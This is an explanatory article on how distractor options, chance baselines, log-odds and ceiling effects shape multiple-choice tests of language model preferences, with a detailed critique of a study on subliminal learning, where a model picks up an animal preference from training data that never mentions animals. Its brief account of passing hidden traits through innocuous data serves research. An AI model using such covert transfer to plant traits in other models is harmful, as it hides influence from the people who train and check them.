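# Distractor options in multiple-choice tests of language model preferences

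## Multiple-choice preference questions and what they measure

A multiple-choice preference test measures which answer a language model favours when several are equally acceptable. The researcher writes a question, lists the permitted answers under letters, and records which letter the model gives or how much probability it puts on each one. Researchers have used such questions about animals, baby names, countries and investments to find out what a model favours by default or whether a round of training has changed its preferences. The list of answers matters as much as the question, since the model can only choose from that list. Researchers therefore sometimes add options that they aren't interested in for their own sake, called distractors, which can change the result in ways that are easy to miss.

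### The parts of a question

For example, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Name your favorite animal." The option set is the five answers offered: phoenix (A), cat (B), penguin (C), panda (D) and lion (E). The model has to reply with one letter.

Suppose the researchers want to detect a liking for cats. Cat is the target, and the other four animals are its rivals. Two of the rivals, the panda and the lion, are also targets in the same study, because the researchers tried to instil a liking for them in other models. The phoenix and the penguin are distractors, meaning animals that the researchers did not try to make any model like.

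The test also needs a control model, which goes through the same training as the model under test, minus the signal that should create the preference. The preference shift is the difference between the two models' results for the target on the same question.

### No right answer

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a user asking when Netflix was founded with one asking what to name a child. The Netflix question has one right answer, so a test of such questions is scored by the share answered correctly, and a distractor is a wrong date that looks plausible to someone who does not know. A question about which animal a model prefers has no right answer, so a model that picks a phoenix over a cat has made no mistake.

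Choices with more at stake can also lack a correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Analysis cannot settle how much risk a given return is worth. They add that a model may reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference, so a high score on knowledge tests does not show that a model has one. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied requests for a number between 1 and 30, where any integer in the range is valid. They define preference as the way a model distributes probability over the valid answers in a given context. This definition does not involve wanting or enjoying, and it is the one that a multiple-choice test can support.

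Preference questions have no answer key, so a researcher can interpret a result such as "40 per cent cat" only by comparing it with something else. The simplest comparison is the chance level, which is 1/k for a list of k options (50 per cent with two options, 20 per cent with five). Blumer and colleagues used pairs, so their chance level was 50 per cent. The five models in their main comparison were well above this, picking the larger number 70 to 79 per cent of the time. But they also simulated choosers that each followed a random, fixed ranking of the numbers, and one of these picked the larger number only 41 per cent of the time, a statistically significant departure from chance. Such a departure can therefore show that a chooser has some ranking without showing that the ranking is based on the feature under study.

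Chance is also a poor baseline because models have favourites before anyone experiments on them. In Huang and Liu's test, Qwen3-4B (a small open model from Alibaba) gave the number 17 a rescaled probability of 0.79, where chance would be 0.033. The larger Qwen3-8B split almost all of its probability between 15 and 17. Anyone who trained Qwen3-4B to like 17 and then compared it with chance would find a very large effect, nearly all of which existed before the training. Comparison with chance is the right way to test whether a model favours something, but testing whether training changed what it favours requires comparison with the control model.

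### Two ways to read the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To choose each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and samples one token from them.

Researchers can measure a preference by asking the question many times and counting the letters the model gives. They have few other options when a company does not expose the model's scores, and Buchanan and Foster used counts for most of the commercial models in their sample. Counts are subject to sampling error. If the true share of cat is 40 per cent, an estimate from a hundred replies has a standard error of about five percentage points. Counting also requires the model to draw its replies at random. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most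 probable token. Huang and Liu point out that repeatedly getting the same greedy answer does not show that the probability is concentrated on that answer. A model with 21 per cent on cat and 19.75 per cent on each of the other four animals would choose cat every time.

The alternative is to read the letters' probabilities directly. With an open model this takes a single forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) and involves no sampling error for that prompt. The probabilities of the five letters rarely add up to exactly one, because some probability goes to other tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) lists whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of a chain of reasoning among them. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, Qwen 3 14B put nearly all its probability on the permitted letters, while Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter elsewhere. Researchers therefore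 divide each letter's probability by the sum over all the permitted letters, so that they add up to one. Without this step, a model that had become better at following the answer format would seem to have a stronger preference for cats. Some tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space in front, and Buchanan and Foster add their probabilities together before rescaling.

The two readouts should agree over many replies if the model samples from its unaltered probabilities and starts each reply with the answer letter. Otherwise they may differ. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites earlier work in which the top-ranked first letter frequently differed from the answer the model then wrote. Huang and Liu also warn against treating their rescaled scores as the frequencies of unrestricted replies.

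### From logits to log-odds

The step from scores to probabilities is the softmax rule. If uᵢ is the logit of option i, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. In the model itself the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but that larger denominator is the same for every letter and cancels when the researcher rescales. The formula assumes a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting by which the model divides all logits before it applies the rule; low values push probability towards the top option and high values spread it out.

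Psychologists had the same formula long before language models existed. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive value v, and that a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total value on offer:

P(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ.

If vᵢ = exp(uᵢ), Luce's rule becomes softmax. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note the equivalence in the other direction, where setting u = ln v turns Luce's rule into what economists call the multinomial logit model. The probabilities depend only on the ratios of the values, so they stay the same if every vᵢ is doubled or the same constant is added to every logit uᵢ.

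The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for a control model and a model trained towards cat. The log-odds of cat against another animal are the natural logarithm of cat's probability divided by the other animal's, measured in nats.

| Option | Role | Control, raw | Control, rescaled | Trained, rescaled | Log-odds of cat against it, control | Log-odds of cat against it, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
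| A. phoenix | distractor | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 2.64 |
| B. cat | target | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.70 | – | – |
| C. penguin | distractor | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 2.64 |
| D. panda | rival | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| E. lion | rival | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| all other tokens | – | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |

The control model's probabilities for the five letters add up to 0.80, so the rescaled share of cat is 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40. The log-odds of cat against lion are ln(0.40 / 0.20) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The raw column gives the same answer, ln(0.32 / 0.16), because rescaling divides both probabilities by 0.80. Zero would mean that cat and lion were equally likely, and a negative value would mean that lion was more likely.

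In the trained model, the log-odds against lion are ln(0.70 / 0.10) = 1.95. The preference shift is thus 1.25 nats in log-odds, or 30 percentage points in share. The log-odds shift is the same against every rival, as happens when training raises the logit of B by 1.25 and leaves the other four unchanged. Under Luce's rule, the control values could be 4 for cat, 2 each for panda and lion, and 1 for each distractor, and training has multiplied cat's value by 3.5.

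Log-odds can also compare the target with all its rivals at once. For the control model, this gives ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41, which is negative even though the target is the most popular animal on the list. Readers of published log-odds need to know which comparison was used. At chance, log-odds against one named rival are zero for any number of options, while log-odds against all rivals together are ln(1/(k − 1)) for k options, or −1.39 with five.

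### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's rule, the odds of cat against lion are v for cat divided by v for lion. No other animal appears in that ratio, so adding or removing a distractor does not change the odds if the values stay the same. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Without the phoenix and the penguin in the control model's list, the rule predicts 4/8 = 0.50 for cat and 0.25 each for panda and lion. Cat's share rises, as does the chance level, from 20 to 33 per cent, but cat is still twice as likely as lion.

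Luce stated the idea as an axiom about probabilities. The chance of picking cat from the long list should equal the chance of picking it from the short list, times the chance that a choice from the long list is an animal on the short list. In the example, 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, which matches the chance of picking cat from the long list.

Luce's rule fits any single list perfectly, because whatever five positive probabilities a model produces can be taken as the values v. Data can contradict the rule only when the same options appear in more than one list. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm worked out which collections of lists permit a test. The simplest is a pair of lists that share two options, such as one with only cat and lion and another with cat, lion and three other options. Many published preference tests use one fixed list, so their data cannot test the rule.

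In a language model, this distinction comes from how the logits are computed. Within one prompt the logits are fixed, so IIA follows by arithmetic, as Buchanan and Foster note. Adding an option changes the input, so the network recomputes all the logits, and its design doesn't guarantee that the gap between cat and lion will stay the same. The gap often changed in Buchanan and Foster's experiments.

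IIA is a demanding assumption for people too. A tradition in psychology dating to Louis Thurstone in 1927 supposes that each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and that the chooser takes whichever is highest at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that such a chooser obeys Luce's rule across pairs and triples only if the noise follows the double exponential distribution, a lopsided, bell-like curve. With the normal curve, which Thurstone used, the odds between two options can depend on what else is available. Drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to adding double exponential noise to the logits and taking the largest, which is why Buchanan and Foster can treat logits as the utilities of economic theory. This equivalence describes only how a token is drawn and doesn't make the logits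 stable from one prompt to the next.

### One list, one wording

The test measures the distribution of a model's choices over this list in this wording. The v in Luce's rule belongs to the letter B in one particular prompt, so it combines any preference for cats with any tendency to choose the second option or the letter B. It therefore may not reflect a stable preference for cats.

Blumer and colleagues found that nearly identical instructions could produce different outcomes. They gave a model each pair of items in both orders and with 50 paraphrases of the same question, making 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item. Asking which item the model would "select first" may favour the item that comes earlier in the alphabet, but more often they saw no obvious reason for the difference.

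Averaging over paraphrases is sensible, but it doesn't address other sources of variation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences among fifteen countries across settings such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, and found that changing the setting moved the preferences far more than paraphrasing did. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating eighteen two-way dilemmas into English shifted choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average across eight models. Models also differ in how susceptible they are. Of the thirty in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), some moved by more than 20 percentage points between framings of the same choice, while others hardly moved.

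The format also affects the answer, since a model that must reply with a letter will give one even when it would otherwise have declined to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a version of the test that adds "equal preference" and "depends" to the two original options, so that such a model can answer without choosing between them.

This does not mean that models choose at random. Buchanan and Foster checked whether a model that preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, in separate questions, also preferred A to C. The rate of consistent answers ranged from 86 to 100 per cent across the twelve models. This is good evidence of a stable ordering, but each portfolio comes with two numbers that a model can compare, so the result may not extend to questions without numbers, such as those about favourite animals.

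A control model helps with some of these problems, because both models get the same list and wording, so any effect the wording has on both alike cancels out of the preference shift. It is hard to say how far one can rely on this. In the translated dilemmas, the absolute levels changed, but Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models kept their relative order. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked 105 models open questions such as "Name a tree", found a less stable order. Oak made up 94 per cent of answers when the models had to reply in one word and 95 per cent when they did not, but the ranking of models by how unusual their answers were correlated at only 0.58 between the two formats.

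## The five-animal test, a published design with two distractors

The question about the phoenix, cat, penguin, panda and lion comes from a test that Magistrali and three colleagues at ETH Zurich published in March 2026. They wanted to find out whether a language model can acquire a preference for an animal from training data that never mentions animals. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, with the cat, lion and panda as targets.

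### The preference that the test was meant to detect

Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and co-workers reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model trained on the remaining replies sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentions cats.

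Magistrali and colleagues biased the model that judged the data rather than the model that wrote it. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge (also Qwen 2.5 7B) scored each sequence under a neutral system prompt and under one that favoured the target animal. The student then trained on labels that marked the sequence with the largest gap between the two scores as preferred.

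Preferences of this kind are hard to measure because they can appear or disappear with small changes in the set-up. Nief and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred cats, then asked it open questions about its favourite animal. At one training setting, 39.0 per cent of its replies mentioned the cat when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only 2.6 per cent did without one. The untrained model's rate was 9.5 per cent, so a test without the system prompt would have missed the preference.

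The effect also depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that it is typically absent when training adjusts all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, can produce strong transfer. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, did obtain transfer without LoRA, by steering the teacher's internal activations instead of giving it a prompt. Tests for subliminal learning therefore have to allow for faint or absent effects.

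### The list and the reasons for it

After training, Magistrali and colleagues asked each model 50 rewordings of the favourite-animal question and scored the answers by the rescaled probabilities of the five answer letters.

A fixed list avoids the ambiguous replies that open questions allow. Nief and colleagues counted replies that contained the target's name, and found that students trained towards the wolf often gave "wolverine" as their favourite animal. It is unclear whether that should count. With five lettered options, every answer is one of the five animals, but a preference for wolverines would not appear in the results.

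The list includes all three targets, so every student can be asked the same questions. The phoenix and the penguin are the only options that are not targets.

Magistrali and colleagues included the two extra animals because they expected them to reduce spurious signals, increase the test's discriminative power and prevent the ceiling that can arise when a model has few alternatives. A spurious signal can arise with the three-animal list if training makes a student less inclined to answer "panda" for reasons unrelated to cats. The lost probability has to go to the cat or the lion, and whichever animal receives it will appear to have gained. A distractor can take some of that probability. Discriminative power and the ceiling both depend on how far the target's share can rise, and a longer list usually lowers its starting share. These arguments are sensible, but the study didn't test them by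 running the same test with a shorter list.

The choice of distractors is also open to question because, according to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's group had transferred a preference to this Qwen model for only four animals, including the phoenix and the penguin.

Magistrali and colleagues do not state on their project page whether they shuffled the animals between questions. In the published example, the cat is B, the panda D and the lion E. If they kept this order throughout, training that made a student more inclined to answer "B" would look like a new liking for cats, and comparing the student with the control would not remove the error.

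### Normal, swapped and control

Each item in the training data consists of a prompt, a sequence the judge preferred and one it rejected. In the "normal" condition, the student trains on the judge's labels unchanged. In the "swapped" condition, the researchers reverse the labels, so the student learns from the sequences the judge rejected. If the labels transmit a liking for cats, normal training should raise the cat's probability and swapped training should lower it.

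The control is the baseline from which the normal and swapped students should both differ. Magistrali and colleagues describe it on the project page as "unaligned", which suggests a student with no training on the judge's labels. A stricter control would go through the same training with labels from an unbiased judge, because any round of training can change a model's answers, whatever the labels contain. A comparison with an untrained control includes that general effect, but most of it cancels when the normal and swapped students are compared with each other, since both were trained.

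The researchers trained students in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the student to reproduce the chosen sequence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen sequence relative to the rejected one. The third method is SFT followed by DPO. The study also includes a baseline that follows Cloud's original procedure, in which the biased model generates the training data itself.

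### Shifts and win rates

The table below gives the results after one round of training. The shift is the average change in the target's score. The win rate is the share of the 50 questions on which the first model named in the column gave the target a higher probability than the second did.

| Target | Training | Normal vs control: shift | Win rate | Swapped vs control: shift | Win rate | Normal vs swapped: shift | Win rate |
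|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Baseline | +6.52 | 96% | – | – | – | – |
| Cat | SFT | +0.90 | 66% | −0.32 | 28% | 1.22 | 70% |
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | 80% | −7.87 | 2% | 13.34 | 82% |
| Cat | SFT, then DPO | +2.13 | 74% | −4.44 | 2% | 6.57 | 80% |
| Lion | Baseline | +1.40 | 60% | – | – | – | – |
| Lion | SFT | +1.98 | 98% | −0.28 | 22% | 2.26 | 96% |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | 96% | −3.73 | 4% | 13.24 | 96% |
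| Lion | SFT, then DPO | +8.01 | 96% | −4.12 | 2% | 12.13 | 98% |
| Panda | Baseline | +4.64 | 88% | – | – | – | – |
| Panda | SFT | +1.04 | 72% | −0.31 | 18% | 1.35 | 84% |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | 44% | −1.07 | 28% | 1.36 | 52% |
| Panda | SFT, then DPO | +4.47 | 74% | −0.01 | 56% | 4.48 | 70% |

The published tables give the shifts without a unit. On the project page, Magistrali and colleagues refer to effects of more than 13 "points", but they caption a related bar chart as a difference in logits. A shift of 9.51 percentage points could take the lion from 20 per cent to about 30, whereas a shift of 9.51 nats in log-odds would multiply its odds by about 13,500. Percentage points seem more likely, since the researchers scored the test with rescaled probabilities, but readers cannot safely compare these shifts with those of another study until the unit is certain.

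As the researchers predicted, normal training raised the target's average score in all twelve cells, and swapped training lowered it in all nine, although by only 0.01 for the panda after SFT and DPO. This consistency is the best evidence in the study that the labels transmitted something about the judge's animal.

Chance for the win rates is 50 per cent however many animals are listed, because two models with the same preferences would each give the cat the higher probability about half the time. A swapped student with a 2 per cent win rate gave the cat a lower probability than the control did on 49 questions out of 50, a strong reversal that a working signal should produce. The caption in the paper describes swapped win rates of 2 to 34 per cent as near chance, but the project page correctly describes them as well below it. The error may come from the 20 per cent chance of picking one animal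 out of five.

The panda results are less convincing than the paper's claim that normal students consistently beat the control, with win rates between 66 and 98 per cent. The panda's win rate was 44 per cent after DPO and fell to 40 per cent after a second round. The panda's existing popularity may partly explain this. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen strongly prefers it by default, at least in open questions, and a popular target has less room to rise. But SFT followed by DPO raised the panda by 4.47, compared with 0.29 for DPO alone, so if the students shared a control, lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

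### The win rate reached a ceiling anyway

Magistrali and colleagues added distractors partly to avoid a ceiling, but the win rate still had one. For the lion, SFT produced a shift of +1.98 and beat the control on 98 per cent of questions. DPO produced a shift almost five times as large, +9.51, and beat the control on 96 per cent. In the comparison between normal and swapped students, the win rate was 96 per cent for both a total shift of 2.26 and one of 13.24. On 50 questions, 96 and 98 per cent are 48 and 49 wins, so the win rate could hardly have gone higher.

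This happens because a win counts the same whether the target's probability rose by a hair or doubled. Suppose that the shift varies from question to question along a normal curve, with mean δ and standard deviation σ. The expected win rate is then

W = Φ(δ/σ),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below the given value. If the mean shift is twice the spread, the win rate is about 98 per cent. If it is three times the spread, the win rate is 99.9 per cent, which 50 questions cannot distinguish from a perfect score. No distractor can prevent this, because the ceiling comes from counting wins and would exist for a list of any length.

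The formula also explains why win rates and shifts can rank training methods differently. A win rate depends on both the size of the shift and how evenly it is spread over the questions. For the panda, SFT and DPO separated the normal student from the swapped one by nearly the same amount, 1.35 and 1.36, but the win rate was 84 per cent for SFT and 52 per cent for DPO. SFT must have produced a modest difference on most questions, while a few large differences probably accounted for most of the average after DPO.

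The total shift and the win rate also changed differently in a second round of training. The researchers had the trained students write new sequences, had the judge label them and trained again. After the second round of SFT, the total shift had grown from 1.22 to 1.92 for the cat, from 2.26 to 3.72 for the lion and from 1.35 to 1.92 for the panda. The win rate of normal over swapped students did not reflect this growth. It stayed at 96 per cent for the lion and 84 per cent for the panda, and fell from 70 to 68 per cent for the cat. With DPO, the total shift for the cat fell from 13.34 to 8.24 while the win rate rose from 82 to 88 per cent.

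Win rates are useful for checking whether a shift is general or confined to a few wordings, which an average can hide. The shifts are a better measure of which of two students has the stronger preference.

### When both trainings beat the control

In the main experiments, the judge's scores came directly from the probabilities it assigned to the student's sequences. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge closer to those in ordinary use, which read two sequences and named the one it preferred. To limit this judge's biases, they labelled the sequences M and I to avoid the usual associations of A and B, presented every pair in both orders, and averaged the probabilities.

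With the unmodified Qwen model as judge, biased only by its system prompt, the normal student beat the control for the cat on 82 per cent of questions, slightly more than the 80 per cent in the main DPO experiment. But the swapped student, which had trained on the opposite labels, beat the control on 100 per cent. The 82 per cent therefore can't be taken as evidence of successful transmission, because a liking for cats in the labels could not have raised the cat's probability in both students, and something else about the training must have done so.

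The pattern was the same for the lion, with 72 per cent for the normal student and 100 per cent for the swapped one. The panda's figures were 54 and 66 per cent, which are too close to chance to conclude much from.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this judge as producing near-zero separation between the two students, and they take that as a sign of robustness. For the cat, the normal student's win rate over the swapped student was indeed 0 per cent, but a win rate of zero does not mean that the students were alike. It means that the swapped student gave the cat a higher probability on all 50 questions. The students differed consistently, in the opposite direction to the one the judge's bias should have produced. (The researchers acknowledge the reversal elsewhere on the project page.)

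The shifts in the main experiment can be separated into a part that follows the labels and a part that does not. If c is the change common to both students and s is the change due to the direction of the labels, then

normal shift = c + s and swapped shift = c − s,

which gives s = (normal − swapped)/2 and c = (normal + swapped)/2. For the cat after DPO, s is 6.67 and c is −1.20, so the labels account for nearly all of the movement. For the panda after SFT and DPO, s is 2.24 and c is 2.23. About half of the normal student's apparent gain of 4.47 would then have nothing to do with which sequences the judge preferred. The calculation assumes that reversing the labels exactly reverses their effect, which may not be true, but it shows how much a comparison with the control alone can overstate the result.

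Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, designed their study around this problem. They trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning, with a judge that scored the student's invented words or numbers. They paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal, and measured transfer as half the difference between the two runs' changes. They used pairs because students also change for unrelated reasons, such as learning the required format or drifting towards more typical outputs. The standard deviation of this shared change was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal they were looking for. Their training method was different, so those ratios may not apply to the five-animal test. Still, the pairwise judge's results suggest that the test has the same weakness when it relies on the control.

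The longer list could help to identify the cause. If training had only shifted probability away from the phoenix, for example, several of the other animals would have gained together. The published win rates cover only the targets, so they can't show whether this happened. For the main experiment, the bar chart is more informative because it covers all five animals. The target always showed the largest absolute difference between the normal and swapped students, which would be unlikely if training had changed the answers at random. Absolute differences omit direction, so the chart has to be read together with the signs in the table.

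### Fifty questions, one pair of models

The published win rates come with margins of error such as 96 ± 2.771 per cent. The margin is the standard error of a proportion:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.96 × 0.04/50) = 0.0277,

or 2.77 percentage points. The exact match shows that the calculation treats the 50 questions as 50 independent trials.

The 50 questions are not independent, because they all ask the same thing in different words and go to the same two models. If one student happened to come out of training with a higher probability for the cat, it would tend to win on most of the rewordings. The standard error indicates how much the result might change with other rewordings for these two models, but not how much it might change if the researchers trained the students again. If the outcomes of any two questions had a correlation of 0.2 across repeated trainings, 50 questions would give about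 as much information as five independent ones.

The formula fails completely for win rates of 0 and 100 per cent. The pairwise results include such entries with a margin of ± 0.0, which implies no uncertainty. Even if the questions were independent, zero wins in 50 would be compatible with a true win rate of up to about 6 per cent.

Magistrali and colleagues don't give the number of training runs on their project page, and none of the margins reflects variation between runs. This is a serious gap in a study of subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues, who used six independently generated datasets for most of their experiments with the same Qwen model, found that the strength of the effect varied mainly with the dataset the student received, and much less between repeated runs on the same data. Anyone repeating the five-animal test would therefore need fresh number sequences and labels for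 every run.

Kim and Choi used between 8 and 28 pairs of runs for each combination of model, judge and animals. They treated the effect as established in 18 of the 46 combinations they could analyse. In one of those 18, which compared a judge favouring the jerboa with one favouring the badger, only 12 of the 16 pairs moved in the expected direction. If they had trained only one pair, they would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing the effect reversed.

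## Why short option lists reach a ceiling

Luce's rule lets a test designer calculate when a short list causes the ceiling that Magistrali and colleagues wanted to avoid, and when extra animals would make the test worse. Real models depart from the rule, so these calculations can guide the design of a list but don't replace a trial run.

### The target's share and the strength of its rivals

Take the lion as the reference rival and measure the value of every other animal in units of the lion's. If L is the log-odds of cat against lion, the cat's value is e^L. Let R be the combined value of all the rivals, including the lion, which counts as 1. The cat's share is then

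p = e^L / (e^L + R).

For the control model in the invented example, e^L = 2 and R = 1 (lion) + 1 (panda) + 0.5 (phoenix) + 0.5 (penguin) = 3, so p = 2/5, the same 40 per cent as before.

Training that strengthens the preference raises L. For a small rise, the effect on the share is the slope of the formula:

dp/dL = e^L R / (e^L + R)² = p(1 − p),

because 1 − p = R / (e^L + R). The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls towards zero at both ends. A shift of 0.1 nats moves the share by about 2.5 percentage points at 50 per cent, by 0.5 points at 95 per cent and by 0.02 points at 99.8 per cent. Shalizi (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, calls this pattern "diminishing returns" and notes that it is common in data on probabilities.

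The slope depends on L and R only through p, so a two-option list and a twenty-option list are equally sensitive to a small shift if the target has the same share in both.

### The same shift with one rival and with four

Suppose training raises L by 1 nat, which multiplies the odds of cat against lion by 2.72. The table compares a list where the lion is the only rival (R = 1) with one that adds three animals as likely to be chosen as the lion (R = 4).

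| L before training | One rival: share before and after | Rise in points | Four equal rivals: share before and after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% → 98.2% | 2.9 | 83.4% → 93.2% | 9.8 |
| 0 | 50.0% → 73.1% | 23.1 | 20.0% → 40.5% | 20.5 |
| −2 | 11.9% → 26.9% | 15.0 | 3.3% → 8.4% | 5.1 |

The three extra animals more than triple the visible effect when the model already strongly favours the cat, but cut it to about a third when the model favours the lion. Distractors lower the target's share whatever it was to begin with. This makes the effect easier to see when a strong preference had put the share near its ceiling, but harder to see when a weak preference means the share is pushed towards the floor.

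How much rival strength is worth adding to a list depends on the target's odds against all its rivals together, o = p/(1 − p), where p is the target's share. Multiplying the rivals' total strength, R, by o brings the share to exactly 50 per cent, where the test is most sensitive. Multiplying R by o² changes the share from p to 1 − p, where the test is only as sensitive as it was at the start. For a target with an 80 per cent share, the odds are 4, so quadrupling the rivals' strength is ideal, and any increase of less than sixteenfold still improves sensitivity. For a target below 50 per cent, every added rival makes the share less sensitive.

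That last condition may well apply to the five-animal test. Magistrali and colleagues chose the cat, lion and panda because the judge model had a measurable preference for them before training, but they published shifts and win rates without the control model's shares. If the control had no favourites, each animal would have started at 33 per cent on a list of three, and a shift of 1 nat would have raised the target by 24.3 points, compared with 20.5 points on the list of five. There would have been no ceiling to lift, and the distractors would have made the test slightly less sensitive. If the distractors doubled the total strength of the rivals, they would have improved the test only if the target's share of the three-animal list was above about 59 per cent. The panda, which Qwen favours by default, might have reached that level.

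A low starting share also distorts comparisons between normal and swapped training. On a list of five equal options, raising the target's log-odds by 1 nat adds 20.5 points to its share, while lowering them by 1 nat subtracts 11.6. The average of the two changes is 4.4 points, which looks like a change common to both students, although the example contains none. The distortion is much smaller for small shifts. After SFT and DPO, the panda's apparent common change was 2.23. If the units are percentage points and the panda started at 20 per cent, this distortion accounts for only about 0.1 of the 2.23 points.

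### Strength matters more than number

The formula for p does not include the number of options. If L = 3 and a researcher adds three distractors that each have 1 per cent of the lion's value, R rises from 1 to 1.03 and the cat's share falls from 95.3 to 95.1 per cent. The test is almost exactly as close to its ceiling as before, although it looks more demanding because the chance level has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent.

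At L = 3, the cat's share falls to 50 per cent when its rivals have a total strength of about 20. That would take nineteen more animals as strong as the lion, or one nearly as strong as the cat.

Knowledge tests, where wrong answers can be more or less plausible, offer some evidence on this point. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled all the answer options for several questions about the same text into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. On QuALITY, a reading test, five questions with four options each became a list of twenty. All eleven text models lost accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, fell from 95.5 to 92.3 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest, fell from 70.4 to 46.7. The gap between them grew from 25 to 46 points, so the longer list separated the models better.

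Eltahir and colleagues then kept the list at the same length but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question about a different text. Every text model scored at least as well as it had with four options. The drop therefore depended on how plausible the wrong answers were, not on the length of the list. In a similar check on RACE, another reading test, they grouped questions from different passages, and the models recovered a third of their loss on average.

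These results support only the general direction of the arithmetic. The models could use each answer only once, so they could rule out options they had already assigned. Preference questions also differ in having no wrong answers. But an animal that a model almost never picks works much like an answer from an unrelated text.

A few strong rivals are a safer way to lower a high share than a very long list of weak ones. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one incorrect sentence among as many as a hundred Korean sentences. They proposed the format because shortcuts can keep scores near the ceiling when there are few options. But models that were uncertain tended to choose options near the start of the list, which would add position bias to a preference test.

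### A ceiling in the scale

In the first row of the table, the preference grew by 1 nat on both lists, but the share rose by 2.9 points on one and 9.8 on the other. The difference comes from measuring the preference as a share. The log-odds of the cat against all its rivals together are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = L − ln R.

The log-odds rise by 1 nat whenever L does, regardless of R. For example, they rise from 3 to 4 with one rival and from 1.61 to 2.61 with four equal rivals. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities can therefore remove this ceiling by reporting log-odds, without adding distractors.

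Using log-probabilities removes almost all of the floor effect but leaves the ceiling. As Shalizi points out, the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. With one rival, raising L by 1 nat increases the log-probability of cat by 0.81 when L starts at −2, but by just 0.03 when it starts at 3.

The paper on the five-animal test describes averaging normalised log-probabilities over the questions, which makes the units of its published shifts harder to determine. If the shifts were changes in log-probability, the lion's gain of 9.51 would require a typical starting share below 1 in 13,000. A share that low is hard to reconcile with the fact that the lion was chosen because the same Qwen model had a measurable baseline preference for it. This is another reason to read the shifts as percentage points.

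Log-odds can make a practically trivial change look large. A move from 99.8 to 99.93 per cent is a shift of 1 nat, just like a move from 50 to 73 per cent, yet the first would change only about one answer in 800. Log-odds are better for measuring how far training moved the model's scores, and shares for measuring how far it changed the model's behaviour. A study that reports a large shift in log-odds should also give the starting share.

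### A ceiling in the sample

Changing the scale doesn't help when the researcher sees only the letters the model returns. If the cat's true share is 99.8 per cent, the chance that a hundred replies all name the cat is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82 per cent. For a second model whose preference is 1 nat stronger, the chance is 93 per cent. Both models would name the cat in all hundred replies about 76 per cent of the time, and no scoring method could then tell them apart.

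Converting such counts to log-odds gives ln(100/0), which is infinite. Shalizi describes the corresponding problem in logistic regression, where perfectly separable data have no best estimate because a more extreme value always fits better. With 95 per cent confidence, a hundred cats in a hundred replies set a lower limit of about 97 per cent on the probability of that answer (3.5 nats in log-odds), but no upper limit.

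A common fix is to add half a reply to each count. This gives ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.3 nats for a hundred identical replies and 7.6 for a thousand. Both numbers are finite, but they depend on how many times the researcher asked, so they can't be used to estimate how strong the preference is.

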